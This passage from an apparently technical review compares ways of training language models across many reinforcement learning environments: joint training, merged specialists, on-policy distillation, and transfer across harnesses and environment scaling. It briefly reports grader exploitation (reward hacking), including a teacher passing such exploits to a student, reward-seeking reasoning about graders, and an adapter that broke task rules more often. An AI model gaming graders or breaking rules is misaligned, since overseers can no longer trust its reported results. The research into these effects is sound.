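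Levene's model suggests a correction to the bottom right of the table. If every update includes all the environments, a model that cannot distinguish them can settle on a stable compromise, as the population did at 75% A, instead of churning. The proof that F always rises rules out cycles in Levene's model. Churn is more likely when the environments come one after another. A joint run could still cycle if its update has no objective, as can happen when it combines partial credit with standard-deviation scaling.

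A fruit fly experiment supports the distinction between simultaneous and alternating habitats. Huang, Wright and Agrawal (2014), in *Genome-Wide Patterns of Genetic Variation within and among Alternative Selective Regimes*, kept populations for 42 generations in habitats that were salty, contaminated with cadmium, varied over time or varied in space. Where the conditions probably favoured different genetic variants, diversity was highest in populations whose habitat varied in space, lower in those whose habitat varied over time, and lowest in those whose habitat was constant. By analogy, training on a mix of environments should preserve more distinct behaviours than training on them in stages. This is only suggestive, because a population stores diversity across individuals, while a network has to store it in one set of weights.

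Alternating goals can also produce useful structure rather than churn. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used simulated evolution to design small networks, including logic circuits. They repeatedly switched between goals that combined the same subgoals in different ways. The resulting networks were modular, meaning that their parts worked almost independently, and they adapted quickly after each switch. Evolution towards a fixed goal typically produced non-modular networks.

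If the same thing happens in language models, training on varied environments could produce reusable components for tasks such as searching files or checking a calculation. The model would share these components between environments but combine them differently in each, so it would be partly a generalist and partly a conditional policy. But Kashtan and Alon's networks were tiny and changed through mutation, so their result doesn't establish that gradient training has this effect.

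### What each reading predicts

Because soft selection raises a single quantity across many niches, finding such a quantity in a training run would not show that its environments share behaviour. The more informative observations concern what happens to the model when the environments change:

| Observation | If one set of behaviours serves the whole mixture | If each environment is a separate niche |
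|---|---|---|
| Developers raise one environment's share | The model improves there and gets worse where the environments conflict | Little changes elsewhere once each environment has had enough training |
| Developers train on one environment alone | Scores elsewhere rise or fall noticeably | Scores elsewhere hardly change |
| Developers train specialists and combine them | The combination may lose some gains because the specialists changed the same behaviours | The combination can keep most of the gains if it also learns when to use each specialist |
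| A task appears with another environment's tools or format | The model still does what the task requires | The model follows habits from the environment that the task resembles |
| The model meets a new environment | It does well if the task needs familiar skills | It does well only if the environment looks familiar |
| A trait earns reward in only a few environments | The trait spreads to others | The trait stays where it earned reward |

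If changing the environments' shares has little effect, they may be separate niches, or they may need the same skills and so not conflict. Training on one environment alone distinguishes these cases, because shared skills should improve scores on the others. The effect of the shares also depends on the advantage formula. When two tasks conflict directly, mean scaling should favour each in proportion to its share, while plain mean subtraction should favour the one with the larger share much more strongly.

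The most direct test for a conditional policy is to change a task's format. Researchers could present a software repair task that a model normally solves in the style of an office assistant's environment, with equivalent tools. If the model stopped running tests or began to write a memo, its behaviour would depend on the setting rather than the task. For a model that exploits a grader in software repair, as in the pytest case, the reverse test is to give it an office task whose grader has a different weakness.

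The readings also differ on what happens as developers add environments. If each environment is a niche, adding more should produce more separate habits, whereas *Physics of RL* hypothesises, based on a mathematical toy model, that variety makes reward-seeking more likely. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on increasingly varied mixtures of environments, with the same number of updates, then measuring how often each copy reasons about its grader in unfamiliar environments.

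## Training on everything at once, or training specialists and combining them

If environments share skills, training a model in one domain should change its scores in others. *Specialists*, which are copies of the model each trained by reinforcement learning in only one domain, may then be hard to combine without losing performance. *To Mix or To Merge* tests both predictions on one small model and compares the specialists with a copy trained on all the domains at once.

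### Five specialists and one joint model

The researchers started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on 14 million worked examples. They then trained copies of the resulting model as specialists in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, using 10,000 to 22,000 tasks per domain from NVIDIA's public data. Each specialist received 400 updates, with 128 tasks per update and 16 attempts at each task. They trained another copy on all five domains mixed together for 1,000 updates.

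The table gives scores on one benchmark per domain. AIME 2024 is the olympiad qualifier, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA-Diamond has hard science questions, IFBench tests instruction following, and BFCL tests tool use. The last row shows a single model distilled from all five specialists, using a method described below.

| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA-Diamond | IFBench | BFCL v3 |
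|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 56.0 | 55.9 | 42.7 | 38.4 | 50.1 |
| + Mathematics | 77.7 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 40.1 | 50.3 |
| + Coding | 61.6 | 65.0 | 46.6 | 39.5 | 50.6 |
| + Science | 64.7 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 40.1 | 49.6 |
| + Instruction following | 67.8 | 60.8 | 49.6 | 59.5 | 50.6 |
| + Tool use | 57.6 | 63.0 | 46.1 | 40.8 | 59.1 |
| + All five jointly | 81.2 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 61.2 | 60.7 |
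| Five specialists, distilled | 80.6 | 63.3 | 55.2 | 59.2 | 61.4 |

Mathematics training raised the AIME score from 56.0 to 77.7, and joint training raised it to 81.2. All the other specialists got better at mathematics, although the tool-use specialist gained less than two points. Instruction-following training, whose grader only checks things like keywords, length and format, added almost 12 points, about twice as much as coding training. The mathematics specialist did better than the science specialist at science. The researchers suggest that the science benchmarks depend more on logic and calculation than on scientific knowledge.

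Tool use barely improved without direct training. The BFCL score stayed between 49.6 and 50.6 for the other four specialists, whose tasks involve no tool calls or repeated interaction, and rose to 59.1 for the tool-use specialist. Joint training raised it slightly further, to 60.7, but the researchers ran this benchmark only once per model, so the 1.6-point difference could be noise. The amount of tool-use training is better evidence that the other domains helped. The joint model did at least as well as the specialist, and if its run drew tasks in proportion to dataset size, it trained on about 15,000 tool-use tasks, counting repeats, compared with the specialist's 51,200.

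Training in one domain did very little damage in others. The study tested specialists outside their own domains in 36 cases across nine benchmarks. They beat the starting model in 33 of these cases, and the three declines were smaller than one point. By contrast, NVIDIA saw severe regressions when it trained Nemotron 3 Super on a single environment. One possible reason for the difference is that a single NVIDIA environment is narrower than a whole domain such as mathematics.

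A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at particular problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with 64 attempts at each, the joint model did better than the mathematics specialist on 12, worse on 9 and equally well on 9. It solved one problem in 55% of attempts, compared with 5% for the specialist, and another in 58%, compared with 81% for the specialist.

### What joint training saved and what it weakened

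The joint run took 10,051 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Training the five specialists and distilling them into one model took 17,230. Joint training used 58.3% as much computing time, and its average score over the nine benchmarks was almost the same, at 61.2 compared with 61.6.

Joint training used fewer GPU hours because it needed fewer updates. The specialists took 2,000 updates in total, at about 8 GPU hours per update, while the joint model took 1,000, at about 10. When the researchers limited each specialist to 200 updates and merged them, the merged model averaged only 57.0. Joint training was therefore more efficient for the same total number of updates, as one would expect if practice in one domain also helps in others.

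Joint training made the model worse at judging its own attempts. The researchers asked each model to judge its attempts twice, once from the final answer alone and once from the reasoning alone. When judging from the reasoning, the starting model scored 83.3 on average and the five specialists scored between 77.0 and 91.1, but the joint model scored 58.1. The tool-use specialist did best, perhaps because its training involved repeatedly checking what the tools returned. Models made by combining specialists scored 81.0 and 82.3, so combining them preserved the ability.

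*To Mix or To Merge* treats this drop as a sign of interference between domains and says the joint model relied on superficial patterns when judging responses. The details suggest the model had become too strict. Its worst score was 27.5, on an instruction-following benchmark where about 94% of its responses were correct. If the score is the percentage of correct verdicts, the model must have rejected most of its own correct responses, and approving every response would have scored about 94.

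Part of the drop may also come from the scoring program, which counted any response without a readable verdict as a rejection. A model that ignored the requested format would therefore seem stricter than it was. The joint model also received two and a half times as many updates as each specialist, and the study does not separate the effect of longer training from that of mixing domains.

### Why another study finds more interference

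Yu and colleagues reached a less favourable verdict on joint training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, on 20,000 tasks. Plain joint training did worse than single-domain training in all five of their domains:

| Domain | Each domain alone | Plain joint training | Joint training with MCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.1 |
| Code | 34.8 | 29.9 | 35.6 |
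| Science | 43.7 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| Tool use | 61.8 | 56.4 | 61.0 |
| Safety | 71.5 | 71.3 | 73.9 |

The paper's own method, MCPO, divides each response into segments at points where the model was uncertain what to write next, then checks whether an update on one segment would help or harm another. An extra term in the training loss strengthens the helpful effects relative to the harmful ones. With this term, joint training beat the specialists everywhere except in tool use. Three earlier methods that only try to reduce conflict or balance progress, including the reweighting method of Ramesh and colleagues, averaged between 52.6 and 53.4, below the specialists' 55.5. The shortfall from plain joint training was therefore not due to a limit on what one network could learn, and reducing conflict was not enough to remove it.

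The two studies agree about coding, where the joint model in *To Mix or To Merge* also fell about two points short of the specialist. They disagree mainly about mathematics and tool use, and the amount of training could explain much of this. A joint run divides its training among the domains, so the joint model can fall behind the specialists even if no domain harms another. *To Mix or To Merge* made up for much of this by giving its joint model 2.5 times as many updates as each specialist, and it used over four times as many tasks as Yu and colleagues. Its model had also been trained on 14 million worked examples covering every domain before reinforcement learning began.

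Yin and colleagues provide a way to tell dilution from interference. In separate runs, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems with a rule-based checker and on 5,000 conversation prompts with a reward model. Conversation training transferred almost fully to mathematics. It raised the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 71.6 to 79.2, while mathematics training raised it to 79.8. Both runs also raised a basic programming score from 58.5 to about 82. Mathematics training transferred only partly to conversation. It raised the score on AlpacaEval, where a model judges open-ended responses, from 4.3 to 29.9, while conversation training raised it to 61.2.

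This asymmetry depended on both the prompts and the reward. Scoring the mathematics problems with the reward model brought the AlpacaEval score to only 34.3, because responses to competition problems can differ in little besides the answer. According to an analysis of errors on MATH500, the gains in mathematics came from better reasoning, with little from tidier formatting.

A run that split its prompts evenly between mathematics and conversation, with the reward model scoring both, reached 54.0 on AlpacaEval, compared with 61.2 for conversation alone. Dilution is a simpler explanation for the lower score than interference, because the mixed run had only 2,500 conversation prompts, and a run with 3,000 conversation prompts and no mathematics reached just 46.4. The comparison is imperfect because the 3,000-prompt run also had half as many updates as the mixed run.

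Training in sequence gives clearer evidence of interference, because the second stage doesn't reduce the amount of practice in the first. Training on mathematics with the checker after conversation training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2. The score on Arena-Hard, a second conversation test, did not fall, so the damage was limited. The reverse order produced a MATH500 score of 83.2, the highest of any run on the smaller model, but an AlpacaEval score of only 48.8.

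*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) concluded that the effects of reinforcement learning also depend strongly on the domain. It introduced Guru, a collection of 92,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and reasoning about tables. In mathematics, code and science, which pretraining covers well, training can draw out knowledge the model already has. In less familiar domains, it is more likely to build new reasoning ability. This fits the results for tool use, which hardly improved without tool-use tasks, while mathematics improved after almost any training.

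### Merging weights

Specialists that start from the same model can be combined without further training. Each specialist's weights equal the starting weights plus a change, and *weight merging* combines these changes. The simplest way is to average the specialists' weights. With five specialists, this shrinks each change to a fifth of its original size. *Task arithmetic* adds the changes instead, usually after scaling them. The TIES method discards each specialist's smallest weight changes, sets a direction, up or down, for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction.

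In *To Mix or To Merge*, plain averaging of the specialists gave a mean score of 53.7 over the nine benchmarks, compared with 48.0 for the starting model. TIES gave 61.0, almost the same as joint training. Task arithmetic, which adds up the weight changes each specialist learned separately, was also close to joint training at 60.2.

Merging still raised some scores and lowered others. A merge of the mathematics and coding specialists scored 80.3 on AIME 2024, up from 77.7 for the mathematics specialist, but 60.4 on LiveCodeBench v5, down from 65.0 for the coding specialist. A merge of the tool-use and coding specialists scored 62.3 on tool use, up from 59.1.

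The researchers also compared which problems each combined model had newly learned to solve. In most domains, the problems solved by the merged model overlapped more with the specialists' than those solved by the jointly trained model did. Merging mostly preserves the specialists' skills, while joint training also produces some that none of the specialists had.

### How on-policy distillation works

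DeepSeek (2026) combined specialists differently for DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion weights. It trained a separate specialist for each target domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each specialist learned first from worked examples in its domain, then through GRPO with domain-specific rewards. DeepSeek also trained specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for length. It then used more than ten of these specialists to teach a single model. This step completely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for DeepSeek-V3.2.

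The method is *on-policy distillation*. The model being taught is the *student* and the specialists are the *teachers*. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a prompt from one of the domains, and the student writes a response.
2. The teacher for that domain reads the student's response and, at each token, calculates the probabilities it would have given to the possible next tokens.
3. The program compares these with the student's own probabilities.
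4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the student writes new responses.

Here, the teacher supplies probabilities for the situations that the student reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. In older forms of distillation, the student learns from text written by the teacher. That text does not contain the student's mistakes, so the student gets no practice at recovering from them.

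DeepSeek writes the loss, which training tries to minimise, as

L = Σ w_i D(π_S ‖ π_i)

In this formula, π_S is the student's policy, π_i is the policy of teacher i, and w_i is the teacher's weight. D is the *reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. For one token, it is

D = Σ π_S(v) log(π_S(v) / π_i(v))

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

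Suppose a student has edited some code, and a single token determines whether it submits the patch or runs the tests first. The student gives submitting a probability of 0.7 and testing 0.3, while the coding teacher gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Then D = 0.7 × log(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.6) = 0.18, and the update makes testing more likely. This update doesn't require the student to finish the task or anyone to check whether the patch works.

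*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a cheaper version, which looks only at the token the student actually wrote. The advantage of that token is

A = log π_T − log π_S

where π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave it. In the example, submitting has an advantage of −0.56 and testing has one of +0.69. The average over many responses is −0.18, so this version gives the same result as the full comparison on average, but it is noisier. DeepSeek uses the full comparison because it found that the noise often made training unstable.

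Distillation gives a separate signal for every token, while GRPO gives one reward for a rollout of several thousand tokens. Distillation also needs only one response per prompt, and the student can learn from a task it always fails, as long as its probabilities differ from the teacher's.

### What the student maximises

At this stage, the graders affect the student only through what the teachers learned from them. The loss includes neither the hidden tests nor the rubrics, so the student is not maximising J, the weighted sum of rewards. The update can move the student towards a wrong answer that a teacher rates as likely, or make a correct solution the student has found less likely because the teacher gives it low probability. A teacher that learned to exploit a faulty grader can also pass on that behaviour, even though the grader never scores the student.

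Distillation also changes the target for a student that can recognise a prompt's domain. The loss is lowest when the student behaves like the mathematics teacher on mathematics prompts and like the coding teacher on coding prompts. Its behaviour is then a conditional policy, although it may share much of the underlying machinery across domains. Like the shares of a mixture, the weights w_i would make no difference if the student could match every teacher exactly.

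DeepSeek says that distillation avoids much of the decline in performance that weight merging and mixed reinforcement learning often cause. In the smaller test in *To Mix or To Merge*, distillation did only slightly better, averaging 61.6 against 61.2 for joint training and 61.0 for the best weight merge. The researchers suggest that developers favour distillation because they can change the teachers' weights and the schedule during training.

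### How other developers use distillation

Another prominent model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash (early 2026), was also built by training specialists with reinforcement learning and then combining them through distillation from several teachers. NVIDIA cites Xiaomi's report as one of its sources for the token-by-token update.

NVIDIA combines the two approaches in Nemotron 3.5 Super. It trains one model jointly, branches specialists off from it, and then distils them back into the jointly trained model. For prompts from environments that no specialist covers, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student from before distillation, which discourages the student from losing abilities it already had (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*).

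The distillation had two stages:

| Teacher | Share of prompts, stage 1 | Share of prompts, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 35% | – |
| Reasoning | 25% | – |
| Human preferences | 20% | 30% |
| Using tools on images | 15% | 20% |
| Reasoning about images | – | 20% |
| Reasoning about video | – | 20% |
| Frozen copy of the student | 5% | 10% |

The first stage had 30 updates with 512 responses each, and the second had 40 with 1,024 each, for a total of about 56,000 responses. The joint reinforcement stage used nearly a million. The comparison leaves out the teachers' own training, but it shows how quickly a student can learn their changes when it already resembles them.

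NVIDIA needed two stages because the skills developed unevenly. Some benchmark scores peaked within a few updates and then fell, while others were still rising. The first stage focused on skills that improve quickly and tend to decline later, such as agent tasks and reasoning. The second focused on chat and vision, which improve more slowly. For agent tasks and reasoning, the teacher in the second stage was a frozen copy of the model from the end of the first.

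In the second stage, NVIDIA also limited how strongly a teacher could penalize a token. If a teacher gives a token a probability near zero, the token's advantage can be a very large negative number. NVIDIA replaced each teacher with a blend of 20% teacher and 80% current student, so that no advantage could fall below −0.22. These adjustments suggest that developers who combine specialists still have to balance environments, since they must choose shares, an order and a stopping point.

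### Where distillation falls short

A student can match its teachers on the tasks used for distillation and still lose abilities those tasks don't exercise. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, mainly with Qwen3-8B. Students taught by mathematics specialists reached 97% of their teachers' scores on the easier tests, but on harder competition problems they scored 8.6 points below the model they had started from. The teachers had lost 11.4 points. Students with several teachers lost 11.2 points, compared with 15.7 for joint reinforcement learning on the same mixtures.

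The students did not simply inherit these losses from their teachers. When Wang and colleagues used a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, as the teacher, the student still fell 3.0 points below its starting level on the harder problems, although the teacher was better at them. Narrow training data was part of the cause. When the data was 90% grade-school problems and 10% broader mathematics, the student beat its starting level on all five tests. In a smaller trial with a 235-billion-weight model, the researchers did not find that the problem became minor in larger models.

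Wang and colleagues also tested tasks that require two skills at once. They used separate teachers to train a student in coding and in reading long documents, and it improved on the benchmarks for each skill. But its score on questions about long collections of code stayed at 44.0, while the two teachers scored 50.0 and 58.0. Joint reinforcement learning reached 46.0 on these questions but slightly lowered the score for long documents. Teaching coding and tool use together raised the score on real software repairs from 6.6 to 8.1, below the teacher's 9.8.

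Wang and colleagues found that distillation did about 3% better than joint reinforcement learning on the combined tasks, across the three pairs of skills they tried. But in a toy arithmetic problem with a very small network, joint reinforcement learning eventually overtook distillation, which had stalled at 80% to 90% accuracy on combinations of two operations. They suggest that reinforcement learning can do better when a model can learn from a checker, because the checker can correct errors that the teachers still make.

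These results are evidence against the idea that skills are self-contained modules a model can call on whenever it needs them. If they were, a student that had learned both coding and document reading should have been able to read long code. The gains in each skill seem to be partly specific to the kind of task the student practised.

### How separate the learned skills are

Merging could succeed because the specialists store their skills in separate parts of the network, or because they have all learned much the same thing, in which case combining their similar changes should do no harm. Easy merging shows that the changes are compatible, but not whether they are separate or shared.

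Averaging the specialists' weights gives a rough test of how much their changes overlap. With five specialists, it would keep all of a change they shared, but only a fifth of a change that one made alone. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the averaged model kept 67% of the science specialist's gain on GPQA-Diamond, 53% of the mathematics specialist's gain on AIME 2024, about a third of the gains in coding and tool use, and 11% of the gain on IFBench. These percentages are only indicative, because scores do not rise in proportion to changes in the weights. Still, they match the cross-domain results, in which science and mathematics benefited from most kinds of training and IFBench hardly improved without instruction-following tasks.

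The evidence from the weights is less clear. Training each specialist noticeably changed about 30% of the weights the researchers examined. For any two specialists, 45% to 48% of the weights that changed in at least one of them changed in both, compared with 18% if the changes were random. The changes to these shared weights pointed in somewhat similar directions, especially among the mathematics, coding and science specialists. This is evidence of some sharing, but certain weights may be easier to change whatever the task.

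Joint training also does not reproduce the specialists' weight changes. Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the weight change from joint reinforcement learning as a combination of the changes from single-domain runs, but could account for less than 0.24% of its squared length. For distillation from several teachers, the figure was between 11% and 19%. Very different weight changes can therefore produce similar scores, which limits what comparing weights can show about skills.

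Specialists may be common among models whose weights differ only slightly from a pretrained model's, so that finding them takes very little training. Gan and Isola (*Neural Thickets*, 2026) added small random changes to the weights of models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. The larger the model, the more often a random change improved its score on a given task. They also generated up to 5,000 random variants of a model, picked the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and had those 50 vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat GRPO for the same amount of training computation, although voting takes 50 times as much computation per answer.

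Gan and Isola call the variants specialists because those that helped most on one task tended to do worse on others. They ranked 500 variants on seven tasks and found that the rankings agreed less for larger models. If that reflects the network's structure, improvements in different skills are largely independent near a large pretrained model, which would make specialists easier to combine. However, the measure of agreement reaches the value they associate with specialists when the rankings are merely unrelated, which can happen without any trade-off between skills.

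Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing the weights. They gave each variant a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, then selected and combined the variants in the same way. This raised a seven-billion-weight model's score on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 80.7% for random changes to the weights. Much of the improvement can therefore come from producing varied answers, selecting good variants and taking a vote, whether or not there are specialists near the model's original weights.

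Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, but one of their comparisons suggests that random variants differ from trained specialists. Merging the weights of selected variants into one model raised the average over seven tasks by only 0.6 points, while combining variants' answers by vote raised it by 11.6. Random changes largely cancel out when averaged, so the small gain from merging does not show that the variants had learned nothing. The five trained specialists kept most of their gains when merged into one set of weights with TIES, which is much better evidence that skills learned through reinforcement learning can coexist in a single network.

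## Whether skills carry over to environments never trained on

Most comparisons of joint training, merging and distillation test a model in domains where it or one of its teachers was trained. Users also ask for work that no developer has built an environment for. Training in many environments should help with that work if it builds general ability. If it instead builds skills specific to those environments, the gains should shrink when the tools, the surrounding software or the subject changes.

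### Five copies of one model, each trained on one dataset

Mehta and Chen's five runs are useful here because each used a single dataset. All started from Nemotron 3.5 Super, and each trained only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Both researchers work at Surge AI, which sells datasets of this kind and built four of the study's twelve main benchmarks, so the company has a commercial interest in large gains. However, the study also includes tests under changed conditions, and many of those results are unfavorable.

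Each adapter beat the original model by 4.5 to 13.8 percentage points on the main benchmarks for its own domain. The table shows what happened to some of these gains when the researchers changed the harness or removed the tools, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Training data | Benchmark | Main gain | Change | Gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +6.3 (2.4 to 10.6) | Another harness | +1.6 (−2.2 to 5.4) |
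| Charts | Chartography | +11.2 (7.5 to 15.0) | No tools | +0.2 (−2.6 to 2.8) |
| Charts | ChartMuseum | +6.5 (4.8 to 8.1) | No tools | +1.8 (0.3 to 3.2) |
| Documents | GDP.pdf | +13.8 (7.8 to 20.2) | No tools | +3.4 to +5.0 in four set-ups |

The coding adapter was trained in two harnesses, and the second test used a third harness. The gain there was too small to distinguish from zero given the margin of error. But the margins of error for the two tests overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the gain shrank. In one of the training harnesses, the adapter gained 5.2 points on SWE-Bench Pro V2 but nothing on the older SWE-bench Verified, which also tests software repairs.

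On software tasks from projects that Surge AI had kept out of training, the model gained 8.6 points at the medium reasoning effort used in training but 2.4 points at full effort. The original model already did better at full effort than at medium, so training may partly have taught it to get similar results with less reasoning.

The chart adapter's result has a simpler explanation than overfitting. During training, the model could run Python code and enlarge parts of a chart, and it learned to measure the marks instead of judging them by eye. On Chartography, the share of attempts without measurement code fell from 38.7% to 12.0%. One ChartMuseum question depends on whether South Korea's bubble lies just inside a wage band. The original model judged this by eye and gave the wrong country in both attempts, while the trained model located the gridlines and bubbles with code and was right both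 times. Measuring with code doesn't help when the model can't run Python. The researchers had also frozen the part of the network that processes images, so training could not improve it.

The document adapter provides the best evidence of carry-over. It was trained only on questions about PDFs. Mehta and Chen tested it on AutomationBench, a benchmark from another group in which the model works with spreadsheets, email and other business software. Its pass rate rose from 13.5% to 21.5%. That 8-point gain is nearly two thirds of the 12.7 points gained by the adapter trained on office work.

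A habit of looking things up seems to have carried over. One task was to convert invoices to dollars at the latest available rates. The original model searched for the company's files, concluded that it could not list them, and used exchange rates from memory. The document adapter found the spreadsheet with the dated rates and used its rates. On tasks that came with a spreadsheet, the share of attempts that never opened the company's spreadsheets or file store fell from 27.5% to 11.7%.

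The share of tasks in which the adapter broke at least one rule also rose, from 34.7% to 40.0%, whereas training on office work lowered it from 37.3% to 32.5%. The rewards probably explain much of the difference. The office environment penalised unrequested changes, while the document rubrics mainly checked for expected values. A model that gets further into a task also has more opportunities to break a rule.

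The adapter trained on complex instructions had similarly mixed results. All its training requests were single messages, yet it gained 8.3 points on MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model remembers what the user said earlier in a conversation. It also more often avoided formatting that a strict checker might reject, but this hurt its performance on requests to indent each line further than the last. It put the lines in a code block more often, the block's unindented markers broke the pattern, and its success rate on these requests fell from 56.9% to 33.3%.

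These results suggest that habits such as looking up a fact can spread widely, even between environments as different as office software and a PDF viewer, which does not fit the idea that each environment is a separate niche. They also suggest that a habit is useful only where the model has the means to apply it, and that it can spread without the restraint that another environment's rewards would have taught.

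### The same task in a different harness

A model can fail in a new setting because it cannot do the task or because it is unused to the software through which it acts. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) separates these two kinds of competence. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three ways in which a model can become dependent on its training harness:

- It gets used to one format for calling tools and makes more errors in another.
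- It relies on the order in which the harness presents earlier messages.
- It relies on the harness to tell it when to reflect or stop, and plans poorly without those cues.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) measured how much of a model's improvement remains when the harness changes. The researchers trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model on assistant tasks, one in a single harness, ZeroClaw, and the other in three harnesses. Both versions used the same tasks and training method, which combined worked examples with reinforcement learning.

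| Training | Score in ZeroClaw | Score in OpenClaw | Score in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

The model trained only in ZeroClaw gained just a quarter to a third as many points in the other two harnesses as it did in ZeroClaw. Relative to its starting scores, the gains were closer, at 42% in ZeroClaw, 29% in OpenClaw and 38% in Codex. Training in all three helped most, even in ZeroClaw. But that version of the model had practised in every harness it was tested in, so its scores reflect that practice and don't measure how well the skills would carry over to a fourth.

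Training a model in several harnesses does not guarantee that it will improve in another. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) found modest gains in the harnesses used for training and no significant gain in a held-out one. *Harness-S* (2026) had more success with a method that uses related harnesses for tasks the model fails in its main one. The gains carried over to two outside harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw, and exceeded those from ordinary GRPO on a fixed mixture of harnesses. The model's results still depended on which harness it used.

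Xiaomi treats harness variety as a separate dimension of its training data, alongside the variety of tasks and environments. It builds what *MiMo-V2.6* calls mini-harnesses, which share a minimal loop but have interchangeable instructions, tools and ways of managing earlier messages. Commercial harnesses are less suitable because their parts depend on one another, which makes it hard to vary one at a time.

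A model can perform about equally well in different harnesses. DeepSeek tested its V3.2 model on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses (its own, Claude Code and Roo Code), with and without extended reasoning, and the scores stayed between 72 and 74. DeepSeek trained the model on tens of thousands of software tasks in many programming languages, but without a comparison run, it is unclear whether that variety explains the stable scores.

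### From generated environments to outside benchmarks

DeepSeek also tested whether practice in its 1,827 generated environments, such as the trip-planning task, helps with tools the model has not used before. It took a version of V3.2 trained only on worked examples and ran reinforcement learning on the generated tasks alone, with extended reasoning turned off. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that this substantially improved results on three outside benchmarks, one that simulates customer service and two that use real tools through the Model Context Protocol. An earlier model that had reinforcement learning only in search and coding environments showed no such improvement.

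There were only 4,417 generated tasks, so a fairly small collection can teach something that carries over to unfamiliar tools. But the benchmarks resemble the training tasks in an important way, since both require the model to call functions to find information and complete a request. Training on search and coding did not help, even though both also involve many steps with tools. This matches the earlier finding that specialists trained on other domains hardly improved at tool use.

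*Rufus-Air* (2026), another published training recipe, reports a similar result. Its developers began with 10,000 tasks from 1,000 generated environments and kept about 2,000 after removing those that were broken, too easy or too hard. Training on the remaining tasks raised the score on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, by 7.8 points and the score on simulated retail customer service by 9.8. Scores in mathematics, science, coding and instruction following held steady or rose slightly.

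A useful habit can also carry over to tasks where it hurts performance. DeepSeek found that V3.2 often rechecks its work unnecessarily in the tool-use benchmarks, until the record of the attempt exceeds the model's limit of 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek does not trace the habit to particular environments.

### More environments with the same amount of training

To test whether variety itself produces general ability, researchers have to vary the number of environments while keeping the amount of training the same. In 2020, researchers did something similar with programs that play Procgen, OpenAI's set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. They found that such programs may need to train on thousands of different levels before they play new ones as well as familiar ones.

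*RLVE* (2025) applied the idea to language models with 400 text environments, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding a route through a network. The model has to work out each answer without running code. The researchers trained each of four small models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, kept the set-up otherwise identical, and tested them on 50 held-out environments. All four models did better with each larger collection. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of data does not explain the difference.

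The held-out puzzles came from the same designers as the training puzzles, but the skills also carried over to ordinary benchmarks. One of the four models had stopped improving after long training on about 136,000 problems. Training it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU hours raised its average score on six mathematics, coding and logic benchmarks by 3.4 points. Continuing its original training for 3,600 GPU hours raised the average by only 0.5 points.

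He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the shape of the curve. They define the loss as L = −log p, where p is the success rate on held-out tasks, and fit the formula

L = K·D^(−α) + L∞

Here D is the amount of one kind of variety, and L∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how much of that variety was added. A larger exponent α means the loss falls faster. When the researchers varied the number of environments or tasks, they kept the numbers of updates and task groups the same, and the amount of text changed by less than 4%.

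They also distinguished different ways an environment can be new. A new *world* is a different code repository, application or website. A new *structure* keeps the world but changes things like the tools or the grader's format. The last column, calculated from the exponents, shows how much of the reducible loss, L − L∞, disappears when D doubles.

| What doubles | Exponent | Reducible loss removed |
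|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structures | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 7% |
| Starting content only | 0.07 | 5% |

Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of held-out tasks, and more variety could raise this to at most 60%. Doubling the number of worlds would then raise it to about 36%, doubling the number of tasks to about 34%, and doubling the number of attempts to about 32%.

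In a direct comparison on software repair, a model trained on 64 environments, all variants of one repository, solved 18.0% of tasks in unfamiliar repositories. With the same amount of training on eight variants of each of eight repositories, it solved 26.1%. He et al. also found that adding tasks had almost no effect when there were very few environments. The ranking of environments, tasks and attempts was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and domain they tried, although their largest model had only 14 billion weights.

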